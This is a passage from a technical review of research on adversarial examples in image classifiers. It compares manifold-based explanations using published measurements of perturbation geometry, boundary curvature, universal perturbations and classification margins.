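Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, proved that convergence can be slow even without low-variance directions. They studied a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and 1, so the safest boundary is at 0. For almost all starting weights, gradient descent approaches this position at a rate of only 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. They think larger networks are highly unlikely to converge faster.

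After t training steps, the boundary in the example lies roughly B/ln(t) from the centre, where B depends on the starting weights and is at least 1 in about 10% of successful runs. For B = 1, getting within 0.01 of the centre would take about e¹⁰⁰ steps, which is impossible, but getting within 0.1 takes only tens of thousands. A boundary 10% off-centre would not make perturbations invisible, so this slowness alone is not enough to explain adversarial examples.

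### Telling the causes apart

The three causes, with overfitting for comparison, lead to different predictions:

| Cause | Smaller starting weights | Much longer training | Do perturbations transfer between networks with different starting weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leftover starting weights | Much more robust | Slightly more robust, or much more with weight decay | No |
| Offsets between classes | Little change | Little change | Yes |
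| Slow learning | No clear prediction | Much more robust | Yes |
| Overfitting | No clear prediction | Less robust | Mainly if they share training images |

The clearest evidence so far is that adversarial examples often transfer between networks. Two networks with independent starting weights have independent leftover weights, so a perturbation along one network's leftover weights would barely affect the other. Leftover weights therefore cannot be the main cause of adversarial examples that transfer, though they could still explain perturbations that fool only one network.

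The experiments with smaller starting weights are less decisive, because each group built its preferred cause into the data. Melamed and colleagues projected their data onto a subspace, which left no offsets outside it, and found a large improvement. Haldar and colleagues included offsets in their simulation and found only a slight improvement. Both results can be correct. The benefit for photographs depends on how large the offsets are compared with the leftover weights, which neither group measured.

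Adversarial training would address all three causes, so its success does not help to choose between them. Haldar and colleagues point out that adversarial examples spread the training data into every direction around the manifold. This closes the dimension gap, increases the variance in directions that gradient descent would otherwise learn slowly, and would also train the leftover weights.

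## Measuring whether adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold

The dimpled manifold model predicts that adversarial perturbations are almost perpendicular to the data manifold, and measurements on real images match this prediction. But in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is also almost perpendicular to any low-dimensional surface. The measurements therefore support the model only if adversarial perturbations are closer to perpendicular than random vectors are, and so far most are not. The measurements are also rough, because nobody knows exactly where the manifold of natural images lies.

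### Splitting a perturbation into two parts

Shamir and colleagues estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder compresses an image of n numbers into a shorter code of k numbers, and a decoder turns the code back into an image. As the code varies, the decoder's outputs trace out a surface with at most k dimensions, which serves as the estimate. To split a perturbation d of an image x, they took three steps:

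1. Encode x and decode the result. This gives a reconstruction x′ that lies on the estimated surface.
2. Change one number of the code slightly, decode again, and record how the picture changes. Doing this for all k numbers gives k directions, which together span the surface's tangent directions at x′.
3. Project d onto those directions. The projection is the on-manifold part of the perturbation, and the rest is the off-manifold part.

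Shamir and colleagues generated the perturbations with an L2-bounded PGD attack that stopped as soon as the label changed. They first computed the norm ratio, which is the length of the whole perturbation divided by the length of its on-manifold part. A ratio of 1 means that the perturbation runs along the manifold, and a ratio of 5.59 means that it is about 80 degrees away from it. They then added only the on-manifold part to the image and measured how much of the full perturbation's effect on the class scores it produced. Finally, they repeated the attack twice, once with every step projected onto the manifold's tangent directions and once with those directions removed from every step.

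### What chance predicts

Shamir and colleagues also calculated the norm ratio of a random vector. The vector's n coordinates are independent and have the same expected size, even after we rotate the axes so that the first k run along the manifold. The on-manifold part therefore contains about k/n of the squared length, so the norm ratio is about √(n/k).

The same counting applies to attack distances. Suppose the classifier is linear near the image, with weight vector w and score m. The shortest unrestricted step to the boundary has length m/‖w‖. An attack confined to a random k-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space can use only the component of w inside that subspace, which has length about √(k/n)·‖w‖, so it must go about √(n/k) times as far. An attack confined to the orthogonal complement must go about 1/√(1 − k/n) times as far, which is only slightly farther than the unrestricted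 step when k is much smaller than n.

The table gives each measurement, with the value for a random subspace in brackets:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image coordinates n | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Code length k | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Norm ratio | 3.68 (7.0) | 5.59 (4.9) | 5.5 (6.5) |
| On-manifold share of the effect | 8% (2%) | 4% (4%) | 2% (2%) |
| Distance of on-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 3.6 (7.0) | 6.2 (4.9) | 5.7 (6.5) |
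| Distance of off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 1.03 (1.01) | 1.01 (1.02) | 1.02 (1.01) |

The unrestricted attack moved images by an L2 distance of about 1.01 on MNIST, 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on ImageNet, while the on-manifold attack had to move them by 3.68, 1.87 and 0.85.

Only the CIFAR-10 perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than random vectors. By Shamir and colleagues' criterion, a ratio above the random baseline would show that the network is biased toward off-manifold directions. The ratio is below the baseline for MNIST and slightly below it for ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues suggested that the MNIST ratio is low because even a linear classifier can separate the digits well.

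The attack distances mostly follow from the norm ratio, so they add little independent evidence. For a linear classifier, the shortest perturbation points along w. If its norm ratio is R, its on-manifold part produces 1/R² of the effect, and an on-manifold attack needs R times the distance. The CIFAR-10 ratio of 5.59 therefore predicts that the on-manifold part produces 3% of the effect and that an on-manifold attack needs 5.6 times the distance, close to the measured 4% and 6.2. The MNIST ratio predicts 7% and 3.7, and the measured values were 8% and 3.6. The CIFAR-10 factor of 6.2 may be somewhat inflated because the on-manifold attack took steps of 1.2, ten times those of the unrestricted attack, and could easily overshoot a boundary less than 1.87 away.

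We can also use the ratios to compare the network's sensitivity in typical on-manifold and off-manifold directions. If the perturbations follow the input gradient, the MNIST network is about twice as sensitive along the estimated manifold as off it, the ImageNet network is about 18% more sensitive along it, and the CIFAR-10 network is about 13% less. The perturbations are still mostly off-manifold because there are many more off-manifold directions. CIFAR-10 has 2,944 of them and only 128 on-manifold directions, so if the network were equally sensitive in every direction, its combined off-manifold slope would be √(2944/128), or about 4.8, times its combined on-manifold slope.

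This is still compatible with the dimpled manifold model's claim that the gradient is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold. But it gives little support to the idea that training produces this steepness because it makes the task easier, since a randomly oriented boundary would give similar numbers. One could reply that chance level is a poor result for a trained classifier. If the labels depend only on an image's position along the manifold, a classifier that had learned only this dependence would have a norm ratio of 1.

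Images with a known manifold provide stronger evidence. Kindermans and Staats drew 3,600-pixel pictures from 100 points on a curve, so the manifold has at most 200 dimensions. They tried on-manifold attacks of nine sizes, the largest 64 times the most damaging one, and recomputed the true label after each change. None of these attacks fooled the network often. Having fewer directions to use does not fully explain this weakness, because longer steps should have made up for it. Longer steps often changed the true label as well, or made the curve easier to classify. When they doubled the width and height of the pictures, accuracy under the best on-manifold attack rose from 94.8% to 98.62%, while the network became more vulnerable to attacks on the pixels.

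### The estimated manifold misses the images

An autoencoder's surface is only useful for this measurement if it passes close to the images. Shamir and colleagues reported the average L2 distance between images and their reconstructions, which we can compare with the length of the unrestricted perturbations:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 2.1 | 7.88 | 38.76 |
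| Adversarial distance | 1.01 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Error divided by distance | 2 | 26 | 260 |

The distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its reconstruction is therefore 26 times the distance the attack moves the image. An error of 7.88 is about 0.14 per colour value, or 36 levels on the 0–255 scale, which is easy to see. The mean squared errors, also reported, imply much smaller distances of about 0.15 for MNIST, 0.55 for CIFAR-10 and 3.9 for ImageNet. The two sets of figures disagree unless the averages use different conventions. Even the smaller distances exceed the adversarial distance on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

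The tangent directions are computed at the reconstruction x′, but the perturbation starts at x. On a curved manifold, the tangent directions at these two points could be quite different. A reconstruction also loses fine detail, so some directions in which real photographs vary can be counted as off-manifold. The on-manifold attack also follows the flat tangent directions instead of the curved surface, so it may leave even the estimated manifold.

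Two of the three autoencoders were also trained on only two classes each, planes and cars for CIFAR-10 and goldfish and white sharks for ImageNet. But some of the CIFAR-10 attacks made the classifier label planes as birds or ships. An autoencoder trained without birds may not learn to represent the changes that make a plane look more like a bird, so the method may count those changes as off-manifold.

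If the estimated tangent directions were unrelated to the real ones, they would act as a random subspace and all the results would be at chance level, so a poor estimate does not necessarily favour the dimpled manifold model. The near-chance results on photographs could therefore mean either that the networks treat both kinds of direction alike or that the autoencoders found the wrong directions.

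Shamir and colleagues also gave visual evidence that the split is meaningful. For a perturbation that turned an 8 into a 2, the on-manifold part darkened parts of the loops as if to open them. For one that turned a plane into a ship, it colored the grass blue. This is suggestive, but Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, found that even random vectors look structured when projected onto on-manifold directions. A perturbation can also look meaningful without working mainly through its on-manifold part. Kindermans and Staats found that perturbations against their noise-trained network concentrated on meaningful parts of the curve but got most of their effect from the off-manifold part.

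### Input gradients and the tangent directions

Bordt and colleagues measured the input gradient instead of a finished perturbation. They computed the share of its length that lies in the tangent directions, which is the inverse of the norm ratio, so chance level is √(k/n). They wanted to know when gradients explain a network's decisions well, but the measurement is the same.

Their most useful dataset has an exactly known manifold. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, generated new digits from random codes of 10 numbers, and trained a classifier on these 32 × 32 pictures. The tangent directions can then be computed from the decoder, with no reconstruction error. The share of the gradient that lies along these directions averaged 0.31 for the standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one, compared with a chance level of √(10/1024), or about 0.1. The gradients were also closer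 to the manifold than chance on the other five datasets, which included chest X-rays and photographs of the retina.

Most of the standard gradient points off the manifold, since a share of 0.31 corresponds to an angle of 72 degrees from the manifold. But the network is clearly more sensitive to a typical on-manifold direction than to a typical off-manifold one. Enlarging the digits to 256 × 256 pixels, which adds off-manifold directions without changing the manifold's dimension, reduced the share, as expected if the number of those directions matters.

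Results for CIFAR-10 disagree. Yi, Lai and Li (2024), in *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training*, split perturbations with an autoencoder whose code has the same length as Shamir and colleagues' one, and found angles between 57 and 81 degrees, with an average of 74. Chance would give 78. In terms of the on-manifold share of length, the three results are:

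| Measurement on CIFAR-10 | Code length | Chance | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir and colleagues, L2 perturbations | 128 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Yi and colleagues, L∞ perturbations | 128 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Bordt and colleagues, gradients used in a user study | 144 | 0.22 | 0.27 |

Only the measurement using the autoencoder trained on two classes favours off-manifold directions, and the differences are small. The other two results also have limitations. Bordt and colleagues trained their classifier on reconstructed images, which lack the detail that the autoencoder discards, so the classifier had less chance to become sensitive to that detail. Yi and colleagues' result is more relevant because they trained their network on the original images, but their tangent directions are also only estimates.

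Bordt and colleagues also tracked the gradient during training on the generated digits. Its on-manifold share started at chance level, rose quickly in the first training steps, and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, though it stayed above chance. The early rise fits poorly with the dimpled manifold model, in which the boundary first comes to lie along the manifold, so the gradients should turn away from the manifold in that phase. The later fall fits the model better. It also suggests that weights left over from the random start don't fully explain the off-manifold sensitivity, because the share would fall only if training added to that sensitivity, unless on-manifold sensitivity shrank.

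High accuracy does not determine whether a classifier's gradient lies along the data manifold or perpendicular to it. Bordt and colleagues proved this with a curve that runs parallel to the first coordinate axis for half its length and perpendicular to it for the other half. The label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the best classifier uses only that coordinate. Its test accuracy is 100%, yet its gradient lies along the curve at about half of the data points and perpendicular to it at the others. This classifier also has the widest possible margin, so a perpendicular gradient is a sign of weakness only where the decision boundary is also close.

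### Local intrinsic dimension

Another approach avoids estimating tangent directions and asks whether the data around an adversarial example look higher-dimensional. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, applied the estimation of intrinsic dimension from neighbour distances to single points. If F(r) is the probability that another data point lies within distance r, the local intrinsic dimension is the limit of

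r · F′(r) / F(r)

as r shrinks to zero, which is d on a d-dimensional surface. With only q neighbours, at distances r₁ to r_q, the estimate is

−1 / [ average of ln(rᵢ / r_q) ].

The estimate is about 1.4 if most neighbours are about half as far away as the farthest one, and 9.5 if they are about 90% as far away. Ma and colleagues expected high values for adversarial examples, because a point just off the manifold can have neighbours from several parts of the data.

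They computed the estimate at every layer of a network, using the layer's activations as coordinates and comparing each image with a batch of 100 normal ones. A simple classifier then used these estimates to detect adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, it ranked a random adversarial example above a random harmless one 98.9% of the time for the strongest attack they tried and 82.4% of the time for the fast gradient attack. Guessing would give 50%.

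However, this is poor evidence that the images had left the data manifold. On CIFAR-10, the difference appeared only in the last few layers of the network, not in the pixels. The estimate could hardly detect a departure from the manifold in the pixels anyway. If a neighbour is 10 units away, a perpendicular step of 0.3 increases the distance to √(100 + 0.09), or 10.0045, which barely changes the distance ratios. Ma and colleagues also tested random noise of the same length as the perturbations. Random noise is almost entirely off-manifold, but at the final layer the noisy images had about the same dimension estimates as normal ones. The method therefore seems to detect the network's unusual reaction to an image rather than the image's distance from the manifold.

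Later tests support the same conclusion. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, varied the attack's confidence setting, which controls how far past the boundary it pushes an image. Larger off-manifold steps should have been easier to detect, but even with detectors trained on the same attack and setting, the detection rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 89% at the lowest confidence to 43% at a medium one and 40% at the highest. Training on all the settings together made the detector worse, with rates below 45% at every setting. When the adversarial examples came from a different network, the detector caught at most 24% of them on CIFAR-10 and 48% on MNIST.

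Ma and colleagues tried to defeat their own detector with an attack that also kept the dimension estimate low, but the attack failed at least 95% of the time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) concluded in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that such attacks were getting stuck, and that high-confidence adversarial examples could get past the detector without targeting the estimate.

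Whether adversarial examples are expected to have a higher or lower intrinsic dimension than natural images can depend on the space in which it is measured. *GradID* (2025) uses the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and hypothesises that these have a lower intrinsic dimension for adversarial examples.

For text, *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) measured how far a sentence's internal representation lies from a learned manifold of representations. Adversarial word changes moved the representation away from the manifold. Random synonym replacement, a good control, did not, which shows that changing words is not enough to cause the shift. But the representations again come from a network, so the result may not carry over to the inputs themselves.

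### Measurements with diffusion models

Diffusion models learn far more of the detail in photographs than a small autoencoder does, but they have not yet settled whether adversarial perturbations leave the data manifold. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) found that purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to a perturbed image and then removes it, moved CIFAR-10 images further from their clean originals. Many researchers had assumed that it returned images to those originals. After a PGD attack with a limit of 8/255, the images were 1.08 from the originals in L2 distance. Purification increased this to 3.64, and a version that uses no random noise increased it to 2.81.

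Most of the movement came from the model's randomness. When Liu and Wei held the noise fixed and purified many slightly different versions of one image, the versions' average distance from their centre shrank from 1.00 to 0.24. They attributed this to the model compressing changes perpendicular to the manifold while largely preserving changes along it. As a rough check, suppose the changes were random and the model removed their off-manifold components and kept the rest. The fraction of squared length that survived, 0.24², would then equal the manifold's share of the 3,072 dimensions, or about 177 dimensions. That is a plausible intrinsic dimension for photographs, though partial compression could give the same shrinkage with a different dimension.

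This shows that a diffusion model distinguishes the two kinds of direction, but not how an adversarial perturbation divides between them. Two newer methods could supply the missing step:

- *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* (2026) differentiates the correction that the diffusion model applies to a noisy image. For noise of size σ, the correction changes at a rate of about 1/σ² in perpendicular directions and much more slowly along the manifold, so the two groups separate clearly when σ is small.
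- *GeoEdit* (2026) makes small random changes to the model's starting noise, follows each to a finished image, and uses principal component analysis to find the directions in which the images differ. It includes a bound on the error of the estimated tangent directions. The method is meant for editing images, but the same projection could split a perturbation.

Both depend on accuracy very close to the data, where diffusion models are weakest. *Energy Matching* (2025) points out that diffusion models do not learn the correction at zero noise, so their dimension estimates become unreliable on the manifold. It proposes a model that assigns every image an energy, whose curvature can be computed exactly on the manifold.

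### What a decisive measurement would need

The error in the manifold estimate would have to be smaller than the length of the perturbation. For photographs, this may be impossible without changing the definition of the manifold. Storing colour values in 8 bits rounds each one, and across the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, the combined rounding error has an L2 length of about 0.44, three times the average adversarial distance of 0.15. Camera noise and compression add more error. At this scale, photographs form a layer with some thickness, so a perturbation can be perpendicular to the layer without leaving it.

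With generated images, the manifold is known exactly because the generator defines it. But Bordt and colleagues note that the best generators need codes almost as long as the images. Even a random perturbation would then lie almost entirely along the manifold, so the measurement could not distinguish adversarial perturbations from random ones. The experiment therefore needs a generator that produces realistic images from short codes, and a classifier trained on those same images and all their classes.

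The measurement would also need better baselines than a random vector. Image networks respond to smooth patterns as well as to noise, and an autoencoder's tangent directions tend to be smooth, so a fairer baseline would be random patterns with the same mixture of coarse and fine detail as the perturbation. Another baseline would be the gradients of the same network before training. Repeating the measurement with several code lengths would show whether the result merely follows √(n/k). An on-manifold attack should follow the curved surface, since *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) reports that attacks within an approximate manifold can succeed more often than off-manifold ones.

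The experiment should record the network's sensitivity in each direction, on and off the manifold, throughout training and for several networks with different starting weights. If the off-manifold sensitivity is there from the start and differs between networks, leftover initial weights would explain it. If it grows during training in the same directions across networks, the cause is more likely to be small differences between the classes. The dimpled manifold model would gain support if the sensitivity grew well beyond its starting level while the boundary moved toward the data.

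## The shape of the boundary near the data

Boundary tilting needs only a flat boundary that runs close to the data, while the dimpled manifold model predicts one that bends around the examples. Measuring the boundary's shape could help decide between them, although neither predicts all of the following findings. Near natural images, researchers have found that the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and that different images share many of the curved directions. The boundary's distance from an image also varies greatly by direction, depending on whether that direction helps to separate the classes.

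In the steep-score model, f(u, z) = g(u) + s·z, a dimpled boundary lies at height −g(u)/s. This surface is lowest below an example with a high score and rises along the manifold toward examples of the other class, so it wraps around the example like a bowl. Its curvature is that of g divided by the steepness s, so a shallow dimple is only slightly curved, and only in the few directions that run along the manifold.

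### Random noise and the best perturbation

Suppose that the boundary near an image is flat and that the shortest step to it has length r. A random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length along the shortest route. A random step of length t therefore makes only about t/√n of progress toward the boundary, and to cross it needs a length of about

t ≈ √n · r.

This assumes that one may also step backwards, since half of all random directions point away from the boundary. The factor √n is 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet. A random step of length √n·r changes each of the n coordinates by about r. The CIFAR-10 network that Shamir and colleagues attacked had an average adversarial distance of 0.30, so random noise would have to change each colour value by roughly 0.3, or 77 levels out of 255, which anyone would notice.

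A curved boundary departs from its tangent by about κt²/2 over a sideways step of length t, where κ is the curvature, or one divided by the radius. At t = √n·r, this departure is κnr²/2, which is small compared with r only if κr is well below 2/n. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proved that the result for flat boundaries still holds under a condition of this kind. It also covers an attacker who searches a random k-dimensional subspace, for whom the factor is √(n/k). If k is 1% of n and reasonably large, the proof requires a radius of curvature at least about 500 times r.

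They then measured the shortest perturbations within random subspaces for four networks, using 1,000 images for each. The average distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted distance for every network and subspace size, down to 1% of the dimensions. With 1% of the dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation only ten times longer than the shortest one in the full space, which may still be hard to see. In one example, they built a perturbation from faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes, and the network classified the resulting picture as a pineapple. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the analysis to other kinds of noise, including sparse and correlated noise.

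These results explain why networks withstand random noise but fail under attack, and they suggest that the boundary is nearly flat in typical directions. They do not count against dimples, because a random subspace would mostly miss any bending along the data manifold. If the CIFAR-10 manifold has about 30 dimensions, a random direction has only a tenth of its length along the manifold.

### Which way the boundary curves

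To measure curvature at a boundary point, one slices the boundary with a plane that contains the input gradient and a direction v along the boundary. The slice is a curve, and its curvature is

κ(v) = vᵀHv / (‖v‖² · ‖∇F‖),

where F is the difference between two classes' scores and H is the matrix of F's second derivatives. A boundary in n dimensions has n − 1 principal curvatures, measured in perpendicular directions, which together describe how it bends at that point. Positive curvature here means that the boundary wraps around the image, as a dimple would, and negative curvature means that it bends away.

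Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, computed these curvatures for two CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN, at the boundary points nearest to 1,000 images. The large majority of the 3,071 principal curvatures were close to zero. The others included both positive and negative values, but negative curvature dominated. They saw the same asymmetry in other networks and on ImageNet.

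An earlier version of the work, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017), compared natural images with images that an attack had pushed just across the boundary. According to the text, the average curvature was negative for natural images and positive for perturbed ones, although the labels in the results table have the signs reversed. The pattern held for 93% to 97% of images. The change of sign is expected, because the perturbed image lies on the other side of the same surface.

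The negative average is limited evidence against the dimpled manifold model. The model predicts a bowl around each example only along the manifold, while the average covers thousands of directions, nearly all off-manifold. Choosing the nearest boundary point also favours negative values. If the boundary curved around the image with a radius smaller than r, it would have a point closer than r, so strong positive curvature cannot occur at the nearest point, while negative curvature has no such limit.

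The directions of the curvature are more informative. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most strongly curved directions near 100 training images and took the 200 that the images shared most. These directions also curved the boundary near new images. The table gives the share of a perturbation's length that lies in the subspace they span:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.25 |
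| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Slight shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Adversarial perturbations lie largely in the subspace where the boundary curves most, whereas the difference between two images has even less of its length there than a random vector. Shifting an image slightly moves it along the manifold, and the resulting change has about as much of its length in the subspace as a random vector. Dimples should bend the boundary along the manifold, so the strongest curvature is not in the directions expected of dimples. Gentler dimples could still exist without being visible in these figures.

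*Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) points out that how easily a network is fooled depends on the distance from the data to the boundary rather than on curvature itself. It describes the link between vulnerability and curved directions as an observation about neural networks, but not as a rule for all classifiers.

These measurements are also difficult in networks with ReLU neurons, which consist of flat pieces and so have second derivatives of zero almost everywhere. Some researchers estimate curvature from differences between nearby gradients, while Paiton and colleagues trained networks with a smooth activation function. They also found that earlier formulas for removing the gradient's direction from H are correct only if the gradient has length 1. Using a formula they checked on simple shapes, they again found a tendency toward negative curvature near images in normally trained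 networks, so that finding doesn't seem to depend on the error.

#### Paths between images of one class

Another experiment by Fawzi and colleagues supports the idea that the boundary is close almost everywhere. They took pairs of inputs that an ImageNet network puts in the same class and looked for a path between them that stays in that class. The inputs included natural images, adversarial examples and random noise altered to receive the right label, with 1,000 pairs for each of three combinations. They found a path every time. A random point on the straight line between two images belonged to the class about 80% of the time, and where the line left the class, small detours were enough to stay inside it. The paths had ten intermediate points on average but were only 0.01% longer than the straight line. A single detour at the midpoint that added this much length would move away from the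 line by about 0.7% of the distance between the two inputs.

This fits the dimpled manifold model, in which a short off-manifold step leads around a region of another class. But the midpoint between two photographs is not usually a natural image, and the same thing happened with random noise. The boundary may therefore be close to most inputs, whether or not they lie near the manifold. *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) extends the work from paths to loops and presents evidence that a loop in a class's region can be filled by a surface that stays inside it.

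### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single small change that makes a network misclassify most images it is added to. If the boundary's orientations near different images were unrelated, such perturbations should not exist. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) tested this on CaffeNet, an ImageNet network, by collecting the directions of the shortest perturbations that change the classification of many images. A relatively small number of dimensions captured most of the variation in these directions, which was not true of an equally large set of random vectors. The boundary therefore has related orientations near different images.

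Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, asked how well flat decision boundaries can explain universal perturbations. If the shortest perturbations for all images have length r and lie in an m-dimensional subspace, a random vector in that subspace has about 1/√m of its length along each of them. A random vector of length about √m·r is therefore enough to cross the boundary for most images, if we can choose its sign for each image. For a linear classifier with ten classes, m is 9, and the universal perturbation is only about three times as long as the shortest perturbations for individual images. But deep networks have a larger m, and the resulting bound is too loose to explain how small their universal perturbations are.

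Positive curvature fills the gap. If the boundary wraps around an image with curvature κ along some direction v, a sideways step of length t brings the boundary closer by about κt²/2. The step crosses it at

t ≈ √(2r/κ),

even though v may be perpendicular to the shortest route. It also crosses in both directions, so one vector can fool images on both sides of a boundary. If many images share the same positively curved directions, any vector along those directions is a universal perturbation. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) makes a similar argument and also finds that these directions are largely common to different images.

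Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues confirmed the prediction on LeNet. They averaged the curvature near 100 CIFAR-10 training images and drew random vectors from the most positively curved directions. These vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of new images, at a fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs. The original search method did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations, which ignores curvature, did worse.

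The average curvature is still negative because only a few of the thousands of directions are positively curved. The dimpled manifold model does not determine which off-manifold direction the boundary faces, and these positively curved directions partly fill that gap. Boundaries near different images face a common set of them, and the sets for LeNet and NiN overlap. Melamed and colleagues' proof of a universal off-manifold perturbation relies on each network's random starting weights, so it would not predict this overlap. The overlap must be at least partly due to the training data or to a bias shared by both architectures.

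### What surrounds an image

Random directions can also show which classes lie around an input. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, started from natural images and adversarial examples and moved in random directions until the predicted class changed. They used 1,000 directions per input on CIFAR-10 and 784 on MNIST, where they followed each direction both forwards and backwards. When an attack had made the smallest possible change, the boundary was very close in most directions, and most directions led back to the original class. Natural images were further from the boundary and typically had a wider mix of neighbouring classes.

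If the boundary were flat, only about half of the directions from a point just past it would lead back across it. The curvature results suggest why more do. A random step of length t moves toward or away from the boundary by about t/√n, while the average curvature κ̄ brings the boundary closer by κ̄t²/2. Once t exceeds 2/(κ̄√n), the curvature term is usually larger, and almost every direction leads back.

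Adversarial examples need not be so close to the boundary, however. An attack by He and colleagues had to fool the network at 20 slightly different positions at once. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations averaged 1.13 brightness levels per colour value, compared with 0.82 for the minimal attack. A defence that takes a majority vote over random points around the input gave the correct label for 71% of the minimal examples but only 5% of the new ones. A separate classifier, given only the boundary distances and neighbouring classes, could still distinguish the new examples from natural images with 90.4% accuracy.

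Paiton and colleagues object that He and colleagues clipped pixel values to the valid range, so the directions on MNIST were no longer perpendicular and covered the space unevenly. This matters for the absolute distances, but probably less for the difference between natural and adversarial inputs, which is very large and was measured with the same procedure for both.

#### Fifty close directions

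Random directions mostly miss the closest parts of the boundary. Paiton and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for those parts directly in ResNet-50 and the much larger WideResNet-70-16. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, they found the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on, up to 50 perturbations per image.

The later perturbations were surprisingly short. In the standard network, an L2 distance of 0.25 was enough to change the label of 98 images in the first direction and 89 in the tenth. At 0.5, all ten directions changed the label of every image. In the adversarially trained network, a distance of 0.5 changed the label of only 28 images in the first direction and 4 in the tenth. The two designs gave similar results when trained the same way, and the type of training made far more difference. Both are convolutional networks,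 so transformers may behave differently.

Flat boundaries could not produce this pattern. Each pair of classes would have one flat boundary, so there would be at most nine between an image's class and the others, and the search would find at most nine directions. It found 50 for every image. The search is approximate and may have split one boundary's direction across several perturbations, but this probably doesn't account for all of them. Tilting in its simplest form is therefore an incomplete explanation for deep networks, and so is the usual drawing of a dimpled manifold, which has only one perpendicular direction.

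Paiton and colleagues also sampled directions between the 50 they had found. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and less than proportionally with the number of dimensions, which they took as evidence against isolated adversarial examples and sharp spikes in the boundary. The growth rate alone is weak evidence about curvature, because with a flat boundary the distance would grow as √k for k dimensions, which is also less than proportional. The MNIST results were less clear. The search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of images, and the boundary often lay outside the valid range of pixel values.

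### Directions that help to separate the classes

If training pulled the boundary up against the data in every off-manifold direction, the boundary should be close in directions that carry no information about the class. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2020) tested where the boundary is close by measuring margins, the shortest distances to it within chosen sets of directions. They used a version of DeepFool restricted to those directions.

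The first experiment used artificial data in 100 dimensions. The two classes differed in one direction, and the other 99 contained random noise. A network with ten hidden layers classified all test points correctly. Its median margin, the distance from a data point to the boundary, was 2.5 in the useful direction and 12.4 in whichever of the other directions the boundary was closest. In three random directions without class information, it was 102. The boundary was therefore close almost only in the direction that separated the classes. But the data varied widely in the other 99 directions, which gave the network plenty of opportunity to learn to ignore them. The experiment did not include directions in which the data hardly vary, which are the ones the dimpled manifold model is about.

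For real images, they divided the input space by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are smooth changes across the picture, and high frequencies are fine detail. On MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. On CIFAR-10, they were similar at all frequencies. To find out whether the data or the network's design caused these patterns, they swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks. For MNIST and ImageNet, the margins largely swapped too, so the data must be the main cause.

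The most relevant test removed the high frequencies from CIFAR-10's training images, which left variation in a quarter of the original directions and none in the other 2,304. A network trained on these images had very large margins in the empty directions, so its boundary was far from the data there. The same happened when a network that already had a close boundary at high frequencies was trained for a few more epochs on the filtered images. Its boundary moved away from the data at those frequencies, although the filtered images contained nothing there that could have pushed it away directly.

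This is strong evidence against a boundary that stays close to the data in every off-manifold direction. It is also hard to reconcile with leftover starting weights as the main cause in convolutional networks, since those weights should have kept the network sensitive to changes in the empty directions. A convolutional filter responds to many frequencies at once, so training on low frequencies probably changes its response to high ones. The results fit better with small differences between the classes, as in Haldar and colleagues' offsets. The dimpled manifold model can still hold in a narrower form, in which the boundary comes close to the data only in off-manifold directions that contain some information about the class.

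#### Why a close boundary can win

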